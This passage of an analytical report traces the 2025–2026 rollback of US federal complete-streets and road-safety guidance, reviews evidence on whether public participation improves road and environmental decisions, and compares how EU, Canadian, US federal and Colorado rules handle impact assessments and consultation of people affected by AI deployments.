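FHWA then took the funding guidance offline for about a year, including documents on the highway programmes for Puerto Rico and the US territories that had never contained the disputed sections. From April 2026 it reissued the main documents without the sections on complete streets and equity, leaving the legal requirements nearly unchanged. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that some will see this as a more faithful reading of the law and others as a lost chance to tell states what they are allowed to fund.

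In September 2025 the department then cancelled grants for trails, bike lanes and street safety around the country. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cancels Trail, Bike-Lane Grants Deemed ‘Hostile’ to Cars* (2025) reported that it withdrew $1.2 million from a road project in San Diego County because the design appeared to reduce lane capacity and was "hostile to motor vehicles". Officials also used the word "hostile" for a plan in Fairfield, Alabama, to turn traffic lanes into a trail.

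On 7 July 2026 Duffy celebrated a new round of grants by declaring an end to federal spending on "DEI bike lanes", using the initials for diversity, equity and inclusion. Critics pointed out that FHWA itself recognised bike lanes as a safety measure. Two days later, a member of the agency's safety office passed on an urgent request from its leadership to change the website, according to an email that Rose (2026), in *DOT cranks up its campaign to strip bike lane references*, describes. By that weekend FHWA had cut its list of "Proven Safety Countermeasures" from 28 to 23. The five that went were:

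- bike lanes;
- road diets, which remove traffic lanes, often to make room for other users;
- speed cameras;
- variable speed limits;
- setting speed limits that are appropriate for all road users.

FHWA told NPR that it was reversing policies that had reduced lane capacity and increased congestion, and that drivers expect their taxes and fees to pay for roads. The department later added that nearly 80 per cent of the population travels to work and medical appointments by car. In a letter to senators that month, Duffy argued that bike lanes favour a few cyclists over many motorists, slow emergency vehicles and make it harder for people in wheelchairs to get around. Colon (2026), in *The Last Straw*, disputes that bike lanes slow emergency vehicles and blames the volume of traffic instead.

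Pollack, who had overseen the expansion of the list in 2021, replied that safety decisions should rest on evidence. FHWA had published estimates of how far bike lanes and speed cameras reduce crashes, and NPR's *Bike lanes and speed cameras disappear from the DOT's list* found no public explanation of why the agency no longer relied on those estimates. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, objected that pedestrians and cyclists account for about a fifth of road deaths. His figure does not contradict the department's 80 per cent, which concerns who drives on the roads. The department now emphasised lane capacity and congestion, and so had gone back to judging streets much as engineers did when they relied on level of service.

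The list does not directly control funding, but a policy expert at the National Association of City Transportation Officials told NPR that it had "helped change the game" for cities negotiating with state and federal agencies. If so, cities have now lost a stronger argument that the list gave them even though it was not binding.

### The last grants and the next transport act

In late October 2026 the department announced the final round of Safe Streets and Roads for All, with 297 awards worth more than $1 billion. In *Trump's Latest 'Safe Streets' Grants Leave Out Bike Lanes and Road Diets*, an analysis for the advocacy group Transportation for America, Womble (2026) found that none of the funded projects used any of the five deleted measures. A third of the money went to projects mainly for post-crash care. The word "blood" appeared 63 times in the project descriptions, and "bicycle" and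 "bike" did not appear at all.

Womble looked only at the winners, so the count cannot show whether officials rejected bike lanes or communities had stopped asking for them. Either way, the department still had a statutory duty to consider the safety of cyclists and pedestrians, but it could meet that duty, at least on paper, without funding any bike lanes.

Congress has not yet replaced the 2021 act. In May 2026 the Republican chairman of the House transport committee and its senior Democrat introduced the BUILD America 250 Act, which would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to NACo (2026), the association of county governments. Duffy's July letter asked senators to restrict grants for bike lanes that slow motor traffic and to support removing existing ones. The bill that left the House committee had no such language, Colon reports.

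With no new law ready, Congress extended the existing programmes to 11 December 2026. APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) reports that both chambers passed the extension by large majorities, but also reports a 20 per cent cut in federal money for public transit. Highway programmes were untouched, according to Wilson's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026). Streetsblog NYC's *Federal Policy Archives* reports that in November petitioners were urging Democrats to abandon the House bill, but that the party's incoming transport leader in the House was unenthusiastic about calls for a better one. In early December, the terms of the next act were still unsettled.

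### What was withdrawn and what survived

| Measure | Force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community and environmental factors in highway design | Permission from 1995, duty to consider from 2015 | Still law |
| The 1997 guide and 1998 CSS principles | Advice | Still on the secretary's statutory reading list |
| Complete streets share of planning funds (2021) | Duty | Depends on Congress renewing the programmes |
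| Complete streets website | Advice | Deleted in February 2025 |
| Memos of 2021 and 2023 | Advice | Rescinded in March 2025 |
| Complete streets and equity sections of funding guidance | Advice | Offline from spring 2025, then left out of the 2026 versions |
| Grants for bike lanes and trails | Officials' choice, within statutory criteria | Some cancelled in September 2025; none for bike lanes in the final safe streets round |
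| List of recommended safety measures | Advice | Cut from 28 to 23 in July 2026 |
| State manuals and local complete streets policies | Duty or advice, depending on the place | Outside the federal government's power to rescind |

FHWA took only a few days to drop five safety measures that its own staff had approved. Congress took 20 years to change "may" to "shall" in the law, but an administration can't reverse that change by email. In mid-July 2026, the matching federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 625.3 Application*, still required design standards to consider community and environmental impacts, even though FHWA was removing references to bicycles from its website that month. A new government can withdraw voluntary guidance on AI as easily as FHWA dropped the safety measures.

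A duty only to consider something lasts partly because it requires so little. Title 23 also contains a firmer rule, which bars the secretary from approving a project that would cut a major existing walking or cycling route, or seriously harm the safety of people using it, unless there is a reasonable alternative route. It is much easier for an objector to check whether a route has gone than to prove that an official failed to consider it. But the rule protects only existing routes, so it would not have helped the cyclists who avoided the old Paris Pike.

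Advice lasts longer when other agencies build it into their own procedures. In July 2026 FHWA also took down a tool for recording how crashes with pedestrians and cyclists happen. Harkey, who had led its development, told Rose that state and local officials might still be able to use it because it was already part of how they track crashes. Massachusetts's design manual and Seattle's complete streets ordinance should also remain usable, since neither depends on a federal web page. Local adoption doesn't replace federal money, however. Fairfield could still want its trail after September 2025, but it would have to find another way to pay for it.

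## Did wider participation produce better roads and better public decisions?

The National Academies reviewed the literature for their 2009 study and found that nobody had methodically compared CSS projects with conventional ones, although FHWA had been promoting CSS for years. Supporters could offer agencies worried about cost and delay little except admired examples such as Paris Pike. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how street design affects crashes, but they know much less about whether consulting people leads to safer streets.

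### A survey of 33 projects

For the 2009 study, researchers surveyed the professionals who worked on 33 CSS projects and any outside stakeholders they could reach. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), that the team had applied each CSS principle and that the project had brought each of 22 benefits.

The sample favoured CSS. The researchers repeatedly cited "excellent" public involvement as a reason for choosing projects, and they dropped candidates whose contacts would not share participant lists or whose surveys were too incomplete. Stakeholders responded for only 23 of the 33 projects. People connected with the projects supplied the names, so residents who had given up on the process or whom the agency had never met probably didn't receive a survey.

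Even so, the teams' answers show where good projects fall short. In 30 of the 33 projects, the team's average score for using several disciplines was 3.5 or more. Only ten reached that level for considering alternatives and all ways of travelling, ten for keeping track of commitments, and seven for using the full range of design choices. Agencies can assemble a varied team fairly easily, but they seem to find it harder to consider alternatives or to show later that they kept their commitments.

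Most teams agreed that most of the benefits had occurred. Stakeholders gave consistently lower scores than the professionals on the same projects, according to the National Academies. The table shows how many projects had an average score of at least 3 ("agree") for each benefit. The totals vary because some projects had no score for some benefits.

| Benefit | Projects where the team agreed | Projects where stakeholders agreed |
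|---|---|---|
| Community satisfaction | 31 of 33 | 16 of 22 |
| Public participation, ownership and trust | 29 of 33 | 13 of 23 |
| Less disruption during construction | 29 of 33 | 14 of 23 |
| Better walking and cycling | 26 of 31 | 12 of 22 |
| More predictable delivery | 21 of 33 | 12 of 23 |

The gap is wide on trust, and the professionals could not judge trust without asking the people concerned. An agency that surveys its own staff to evaluate a consultation will probably get too favourable an answer.

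Professionals were much less positive about cost and time. The team's average score was below 2.5 in 18 projects for the statement that CSS had reduced the overall cost, and in 13 projects for the statement that CSS had saved time. Someone who saw no difference would also disagree with these statements, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the team thought CSS had made the project slower or more expensive. Other teams agreed with the statements, 11 on cost and 13 on time. The researchers had no records to check these answers against, and warned that they might reflect only perception.

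### How much influence people had

The survey also asked about the team's relationship with people outside it. A score of 1 meant the team informed them, 2 that it consulted them, 3 that they were partners, and 4 that they could give direction to the project.

Teams rated their relationship with stakeholders 3 or higher in 11 of 31 projects. They rated their relationship with the interested public that high in only 3 of 28 projects, and the average was below 2.5 in 20 of the 28. Stakeholders rated their relationship with the team 3 or higher in 7 of 23 projects. Most were still satisfied with it, giving an average satisfaction score of at least 3 in 17 of the 23.

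In projects that served as models of participation, organised groups typically had a role between consultation and partnership, and ordinary members of the public were mostly consulted. Task forces with real power over decisions, like the one on Paris Pike, seem to have been unusual.

An earlier study described by the National Academies suggests that the public wants more than this but not full control. Researchers in three states asked people to place public involvement in transport projects on Arnstein's ladder, an eight-rung scale from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On average, people placed current practice at 3.6, between "informing" and "consultation". Their ideal was closest to "partnership", two rungs below the top. They apparently accepted that engineers and planners have expertise they lack. Here too, the professionals thought public involvement was more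 effective than the public did.

### Why the researchers could not measure the benefits

The National Academies' researchers hoped to measure how much time and money CSS saves and how many crashes it prevents. They failed because they started after the projects were over. No project had data for every measure, and for most measures only one or two projects had any data. According to the National Academies, agencies did not routinely record how projects performed. Individual teams kept evidence when they thought it might protect them in a dispute, and staff left during projects that lasted many years. Some people said they had access to the figures but did not supply them.

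One of the few usable results came from Cemetery Road in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Over three years, the rebuilt road had 20 fewer injury crashes, 51 fewer crashes that only damaged property and one fewer death than before. The researchers valued these reductions at $7.11 million, or $3 million without the death, so a single event accounts for more than half of the benefit.

A before-and-after count like this can also mislead. Suppose a city has hundreds of junctions that average four crashes a year, and it rebuilds the ones that had eight last year. Most of those would have had fewer than eight this year anyway, because part of last year's total was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Without similar junctions that the city left alone, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new design. Even a perfect estimate of the design's effect on Cemetery Road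 would not show whether the consultation led to that design.

The National Academies recommended that agencies agree with stakeholders on numerical targets at the start, such as a crash rate below the state average, and collect the data as they go. The same would apply to AI. To learn whether a panel of claimants had reduced wrongful suspensions, the welfare office would need to start counting those suspensions before the panel first met, and preferably also count them in an office without a panel.

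### What changes to a street do to crashes

The evidence for particular street measures is much better. After FHWA cut five measures from its recommended list in July 2026, NACTO, the association of city transport officials, republished the agency's estimates and guidance:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Road diet (fewer traffic lanes) | 19 to 47 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds |
| Bike lane on an urban four-lane road | up to 49 per cent fewer crashes |
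| Bike lane on a two-lane road | up to 30 per cent fewer crashes |
| Flexible posts added to an existing bike lane | 53 per cent fewer crashes between cyclists and drivers |
| Fixed speed cameras on major urban roads | up to 54 per cent fewer crashes |

These figures measure different things. A fall in all crashes may be mostly a fall in minor collisions between cars, which matters less to a pedestrian than a fall in severe crashes. A figure preceded by "up to" is the best result, not the typical one. Engineers can't add the percentages to predict the effect of combining several of these measures on one street.

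Smaller changes can help as well. Some signals in New York City show pedestrians the walk sign seven seconds before drivers get a green light, so people are already visible in the crossing when cars start to turn. Columbia University researchers found 33 per cent fewer crashes causing injury or death at junctions with these signals (Ionescu, 2025, *NYC Pedestrian-Focused Traffic Signals Reduce Injury Crashes by 33%*). The change is cheap because the city only needs to adjust the timing, so residents could ask for it and engineers could easily grant it.

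All these estimates describe the effects of a measure after it is installed. They would presumably be much the same whether residents had demanded the measure, accepted it reluctantly or never heard about it beforehand.

### What adopting a policy does

A complete streets policy can reduce injuries only if it leads an agency to build something different. US governments and agencies had adopted 1,740 such policies by the end of 2022, according to Smart Growth America's *The State of Complete Streets Policies and the Need for More Progress*. But Results for America's *Complete Streets and Streetscape Design Initiatives* notes that most local governments historically used non-binding resolutions. A writer in Planetizen's *What's Incomplete About Complete Streets?* suspected that overly wide roads persisted because many policies were too vague to force any change. Researchers who compare places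 with and without a policy are therefore averaging the effects of firm rules and statements of intent.

The most encouraging national result comes from *"Complete Streets" and Adult Bicyclist Fatalities* (Mooney, Magee and colleagues, 2018), which studied 183 counties containing over half the US population. Between 2000 and 2015, 5,254 cyclists died there, or 34 for every 100,000 cyclists per year. Safer streets may attract more cyclists, which could raise the number of deaths even as each rider's risk falls. To allow for this, the researchers used G-computation, in which a statistical model predicts the numbers of cyclists and deaths with and without complete streets policies.

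They estimated that the policies increased cycling by 2.4 per cent and deaths by 0.7 per cent. For a county with 100,000 cyclists, the arithmetic is:

- without a policy, 34 deaths among 100,000 cyclists;
- with one, about 34.2 deaths among 102,400 cyclists, or 33.4 per 100,000.

The policy averts about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 cyclists a year, reducing risk by less than 2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.0, so the effect is probably real but small. The estimate also depends on using people who cycle to work as a stand-in for all cyclists. In King County, Washington, the number of people who reported cycling to work rose from about 10,000 a year to about 16,000, while injuries rose only slightly, according to the Harborview Injury Prevention and Research Center. The injury count alone would make cycling look more dangerous, even though injuries per bike commuter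 fell.

Studies of pedestrians are less encouraging. *Pediatric emergency department visits for pedestrian injuries* (Wells, Yi and colleagues, 2023) examined 29,300 visits to 40 children's hospitals between 2004 and 2014. Over that period, the share of children living under a county or state policy rose from 19 to 79 per cent, and pedestrian injuries fell from 62.3 to 32.5 per 10,000 injury visits. However, child pedestrian injuries had been falling before most of the policies existed, and the association between policies and injuries disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the year.

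The policies could still have had a worthwhile benefit that the study did not detect. For county policies, the confidence interval runs from a 0.17 per cent fall in injuries to a 0.46 per cent rise for each extra percentage point of children covered. Compounded over a move from no coverage to full coverage, this is a range from about 16 per cent fewer injuries to 58 per cent more. The researchers also left out city policies, so some children they counted as uncovered may have lived under one, and they had no data on how much children walked.

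Quistberg, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Association of complete street policies at the US state and county level*, compared trends in pedestrian deaths across counties. Counties with only a state policy had a death rate 12 per cent lower than that of counties in states without any policy. But their rate rose by 1.2 per cent a year, while the rate in counties with no policy fell by 1.5 per cent a year. More walking might explain the rise, but the researchers could not check this because they divided deaths by population. Their findings appeared as a conference abstract, and the journal later published a correction to the conference's abstracts.

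The evidence is more favourable in Florida, which has one of the oldest complete streets laws. A University of Georgia team led by Jamila Porter compared pedestrian deaths in Florida with the number expected if it had followed similar states or the country as a whole. Florida had between 3,500 and 4,000 fewer deaths over 30 years, according to Planetizen (2018). This estimate is reliable only if Florida would otherwise have followed those trends. Florida also remained one of the most dangerous states for pedestrians, partly because other state policies worked against the law and its transport department stayed focused on cars.

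### Pledges and what cities built

Many US cities have also adopted Vision Zero, a commitment to eliminate traffic deaths and severe injuries that began in Sweden in the 1990s. As with complete streets policies, it is unclear whether the promise changes streets. Ferenchak (2023), in *U.S. Vision Zero Cities*, studied 18 cities that made the pledge by 2016. Only two had a statistically significant fall in total traffic deaths afterwards, and only one had a significant fall in pedestrian deaths.

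Schneider, Barbee and colleagues (2026), in *Examining a Lost Decade for Traffic Safety in Large US Cities*, compared 17 early adopters with the other 83 of the 100 largest cities. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, the rate of traffic deaths rose by 15 per cent in the early adopters and by 40 per cent in the rest. But the early adopters were often denser or richer, and both traits are associated with fewer deaths. After the researchers controlled for density and wealth, the early adopters still did better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

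Supporters reply that a pledge should not count as a treatment unless a city acts on it. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) cites New York, where pedestrian deaths fell by 45 per cent between 2013 and 2023, and Orlando, where traffic deaths fell by nearly 40 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The distinction is fair, but these examples were chosen for their success, and the Orlando figure starts during a national surge in deaths. Ferenchak's analysis gives the argument some independent support. Cities whose action plans mentioned walking and cycling more often had better results, though a word count is a rough guide to what a city built.

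Schneider and colleagues also found that the gap in death rates between poor and rich neighbourhoods had widened. In the poorest neighbourhoods of the 100 cities, the rate rose by 48 per cent, from 12.2 to 18.1 per 100,000 residents, while in the richest it rose by 10 per cent, from 6.5 to 7.1. An evaluation needs to show who benefited, because a city could improve its average by making its safer districts even safer.

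National figures can't show whether the policies work, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The figures do show how much remains to be done. *Why US Streets Become So Deadly for Pedestrians* (Zipper, 2026) reports that US pedestrian deaths rose by half between 2013 and 2022. About 3,024 pedestrians died in the first half of 2025, almost 11 per cent fewer than a year earlier but slightly more than in 2019. Smart Cities Dive reported in June 2026 that the average pedestrian death rate was higher in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019 in 76 of the 101 largest metropolitan areas.

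### Does consulting people make streets safer?

None of these crash studies can answer that question, because researchers did not compare policies that residents helped write with policies that officials wrote alone. Researchers know that bike lanes reduce crashes, and they have some evidence that complete streets policies slightly reduce the risk to cyclists. Consultation could make a street safer if pedestrians persuade an agency to build a crossing, or more dangerous if shopkeepers persuade it to keep a traffic lane.

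The nearest evidence is about the policies themselves. CityHealth's *2025 Deep Dive Complete Streets* (2025) cites a qualitative study of Tucson, Arizona, which concluded that equitable policies depended on persistent efforts to involve the community and concentrate on the priorities of marginalised groups. This suggests that participation can change whom a policy prioritises, but a study of how a policy was written cannot show whether fewer people in those groups then get hurt.

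### Participation in environmental decisions

The evidence about participation itself comes from fields other than roads. Researchers have studied it most in environmental decisions, such as how to manage a river or clean up a polluted site. They usually collect published case studies and score each one against the same list of questions to look for patterns across hundreds of decisions.

In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), Thomas Beierle assessed decisions from 239 cases in response to the worry that stakeholders would neglect science and accept technically poor compromises to avoid conflict. In most cases, he found evidence that stakeholders had improved on the status quo, contributed new information or ideas, and had adequate access to technical expertise. More intensive processes, especially those that aimed for consensus, tended to produce better decisions than those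 that only gathered comments.

*Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 305 cases from 22 Western democracies. It separated how many kinds of people took part, how intensively they communicated and how much power they had over the decision. Of the three, power stood out as a fairly steady predictor of decisions that protected the environment well. A large public meeting whose organisers have already decided is therefore a very different form of participation from a small group that can change the result.

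The US National Research Council came to a conditional conclusion in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). Done well, participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions, and it can also improve the environmental results. Done badly, it can do more harm than good. The council recommended that agencies:

- be clear about the purpose of the process and commit themselves to using its results;
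- provide enough money and staff;
- start early enough for participants to affect the decision;
- include the range of people with an interest in it, and let them help define the problem;
- be open about the evidence, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

CSS asks for much the same things, so this evidence indirectly supports its design. But published cases are not a random sample of decisions. Scholars may prefer to write about striking successes and failures, and an agency may share power mainly when it expects the participants to be reasonable. In that case, a good result would partly reflect easy circumstances. Consensus is also easier to reach when the most difficult people are absent.

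Agencies seldom have to meet these conditions. *The Nature of Context-Sensitive Solutions, Stakeholder Involvement and Critical Issues*, a study of CSS in urban areas, found that how much agencies involved and responded to stakeholders depended on each agency's interest in doing so. Studies of roads and rivers have not established that the environmental findings carry over to AI. If they do, a panel of welfare claimants that can only comment on a finished system would achieve less than one that can change it.

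### Who turns up

Sharing power with participants is risky if they don't resemble the people the decision affects. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings about new housing in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, and matched the speakers to voter records. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-standing residents and homeowners. About 63 per cent of the comments opposed the housing and 15 per cent supported it. In 2010, by contrast, a clear majority of the state's voters voted to keep a law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

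This imbalance arises because neighbours who expect noise, traffic or a lower house price live close enough to attend, while most of the people who would move into the new flats don't yet know that they will and may live in another town. Road projects can have the same problem. Cyclists, for example, were absent from the Paris Pike talks.

The Boston researchers and a colleague examined online meetings in Massachusetts during the pandemic. They found that the speakers were still unrepresentative and still mostly opposed to housing, even though people could join without finding a babysitter or travelling to the town hall.

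These meetings differ from a good CSS process in ways that probably matter. Anyone could attend, and the people who came were usually responding to a developer's finished proposal, which invites a yes or no. A CSS team is supposed to seek out affected groups before there is a design. The Massachusetts evidence is a strong argument against treating whoever attends a hearing as the public, but a weaker one against deliberately recruiting participants. Recruitment still lets the agency decide who counts as affected, and it may choose people who are easy to work with.

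### Delay and vetoes

Critics of participation also argue that it slows projects and lets a well-organised minority block them. Einstein, Glick and Palmer make this case about housing in *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019). Each required permit or hearing gives opponents another chance to demand a study, ask for changes or prepare a lawsuit. They don't need to win, because a developer paying interest on land may shrink or abandon the project rather than wait. People with money, time and legal knowledge can use these chances best.

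Supporters of CSS say that early consultation prevents longer delays later. The National Academies argue that officials who think CSS is expensive often overlook the cost of the opposition and lawsuits that CSS avoids. This is plausible, but their own survey could not confirm it, and more project teams disagreed than agreed that CSS had cut costs.

Both sides could be right, because people can see the delays that consultation causes but not the lawsuits it prevents. Suppose an agency spends an extra six months consulting people on each of ten projects and prevents one nine-year stoppage like the one on the Century Freeway. It loses 60 months and saves 108. Yet nine of the ten project managers will have experienced only a delay, and the tenth may not know what the consultation prevented. If a lawsuit would have stopped only one project in 20, the agency would lose 120 months to save 108. Whether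 consultation saves time depends on how often conventional projects end in serious conflict, so it makes sense to consult more intensively on controversial projects than on routine ones.

Better organisation can reduce the delay. *The Nature of Context-Sensitive Solutions* concludes that some ways of involving stakeholders gather community views faster and make long consultations less likely. An agency can also publish a timetable. The committees on one state project used frozen decisions and minority reports, which give participants influence without giving each of them a veto.

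The veto problem is harder to solve, because the environmental cases suggest that participants achieve more when they have real power, and the housing meetings show who is likely to get it. An agency can reduce the conflict by recruiting people who rarely attend and by deciding in advance what the group may not bargain away. A complete streets policy sets such a limit for cyclists and pedestrians. Removing every power to block a project would not be neutral either. On Paris Pike, that power led to a better road, but more people died on the old one during the delay.

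## Who reviews AI deployments today, and do affected people have a say?

Governments that require a review of AI deployments mostly leave it to the organisation that wants to use the system. The people the system affects may find out about it from a public register or a letter, but they rarely take part in the decision. Companies that develop AI often consult the people who will use or buy a product, but seldom talk to anyone else it affects.

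### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education and public benefits. Article 27 requires some of the organisations that use these systems, which the act calls deployers, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2020. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Colorado passed a broad state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

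| Rules | Who must assess | When | Must they consult affected people? | Is the result public? | Who can stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | No, only a suggestion | Public bodies register a summary, with exceptions | The deployer, or a national authority if the system is dangerous or breaks the rules |
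| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Before the system goes live | No, but the form asks about it | Yes | The department; the two highest risk levels need senior approval |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for "high-impact" AI | Before use | Only where appropriate | No, only a list of AI uses and a summary of waivers | The agency |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Nobody | No assessment; other duties start on 1 January 2027 | No | There is nothing to publish | The attorney general can sue over breaches |

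The EU duty was due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use on the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented welfare office were in the EU and installed its fraud system in November 2027, it could run the system for two years and nine months without an assessment. At the error rate in the earlier example, the system would wrongly flag about 8,000 honest claims in that time.

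### Consultation is optional

An EU deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It does not have to consult the affected groups. A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage at the start of an EU law, says that deployers "could" involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

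The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the European Commission planned to issue a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment during 2026. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written by two human rights organisations, sets out a five-phase method for public authorities. A private company that screens job applicants generally doesn't have to do this assessment, although hiring systems count as high-risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but road agencies rank informing people as the lowest of four levels of participation.

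Canada's assessment is a questionnaire that scores a system's risk and places it in one of four impact levels. Officials answer questions about the decision, the data, the algorithm and the people affected. They also answer questions about safeguards, including whether the department has consulted people inside and outside government. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, its risk score falls by 15 per cent.

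A Canadian department's fraud system that scored 55 per cent of the possible risk points would fall in level III (51 to 75 per cent), which requires approval from the department's most senior official. With the deduction, its score would drop to about 47 per cent, putting it in level II, which doesn't require that approval. Consultation can therefore help a system qualify for lighter scrutiny, whether or not the department acted on what people told it. From level II upwards, the department must also have qualified experts review the system and must publish at least a summary of their findings. Claimants don't count as qualified experts, even if they know the benefit well.

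US federal policy has moved away from consulting affected people. OMB's previous memo, issued under President Biden in March 2024, required agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. If the feedback convinced an agency that a system would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to use it. Under the 2025 memo, agencies should instead seek feedback from "end users and the public" where appropriate. In a benefits agency the end user may be the caseworker, so an agency could collect feedback without hearing from any claimants. The change took about a year and needed no vote in Congress, much like the withdrawal of FHWA's memos on street design.

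### Who can see the result, and who can say no

Canada is the most open of the four. Departments publish their completed assessments on the government's open data portal, where a claimant or a journalist can check what officials said about a system. EU deployers must send their results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database, though not all of it is public. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. US agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses but don't have to publish the impact assessments.

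Publishing an assessment puts a harm on record only if the deployer noticed it and chose to include it. If an assessment of the welfare system leaves out people who have stopped claiming, outsiders can criticise the omission only if they learn of it from another source.

The people who want an AI system mostly hold the power to stop it. A US agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memo's minimum practices, but its own chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. Exceptions to complete streets policies often have the same weakness. In the EU, the deployer notifies the authority of its assessment but does not have to wait for permission. In Canada, level IV systems need outside approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. None of these rules gives affected people a vote, although some US cities require elected councils to approve surveillance technology.

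### Colorado replaces assessment with notice

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required impact assessments, but the legislature dropped that requirement after growing concern about overregulation, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. In US road policy, statutes lasted longer than advisory guidance, but Colorado repealed its AI act before anyone had to comply with it.

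The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on individuals. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. An organisation must give notice that it uses the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, and must look at the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the system's output.

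This gives an affected person something definite to use, unlike an impact assessment in a government file. But each review comes after the harm and covers only one case. Suppose a tenth of the 2,940 honest claimants whom the welfare system flags each year ask for a review, and all of them win. The office corrects 294 cases, leaves the other 2,646 uncorrected, and can keep using the same system. The act does not require it to look for a pattern in the cases it lost.

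The welfare office might not have to offer the review. Although the act covers public benefits, its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and the office could argue that this exclusion covers a system for flagging suspicious claims. Enforcement also looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time post.

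The act does require the attorney general to consult on its detailed rules by engaging consumer advocates, developers, deployers and regulators, accepting written comments and holding at least one public hearing, which took place on 26 October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Organised groups can thus influence the rules for every deployment, but a claimant has no equivalent way to influence a particular one.

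The Colorado act's start date is not completely certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the act, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to apply from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. With some exceptions, businesses there must let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement, and they do not cover public benefits.

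### What the guidance hopes for

Official and campaigning bodies have asked for much more participation than these laws require. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the OECD, the World Economic Forum and Amnesty International. They found five benefits that these organisations expect from involving stakeholders. They surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed ten of them at length, to see whether ordinary practice could deliver those benefits.

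| Expected benefit | Organisations that expect it, out of 29 | What current practice can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
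| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited range of people |

The last column gives the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. It separates two aims that people often confuse, learning about risks and sharing power. Existing habits partly serve the first, because a company can learn about risks from the people it consults without giving up any control. Sharing power means letting outsiders change what the company builds, and hardly any respondent described that.

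### Whom companies consult

Software developers consulted people before there was any guidance on AI. Agile development, the most common way of building software today, relies on close collaboration with customers, and user-centred design repeatedly involves likely users. Both methods aim at a product that people will buy and can use, so a team can follow them faithfully and never meet anyone who is affected by the product but neither buys nor uses it.

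The survey asked each respondent about one system they had worked on. Fifty-eight per cent had involved typical end users and 23 per cent had involved experts in the field. The figures for other people were much lower:

- 32 per cent said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people;
- 28 per cent said that it affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public.

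The public had a part in at most one in seven of the systems that affected it, even if everyone who involved the public was working on such a system. For affected non-users the limit is about one in three. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. That result is weak evidence about the general public, because only about five of the 130 people (4 per cent) involved it and the test could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between the percentage who expected their system to affect a group and the percentage who involved that group is stronger evidence.

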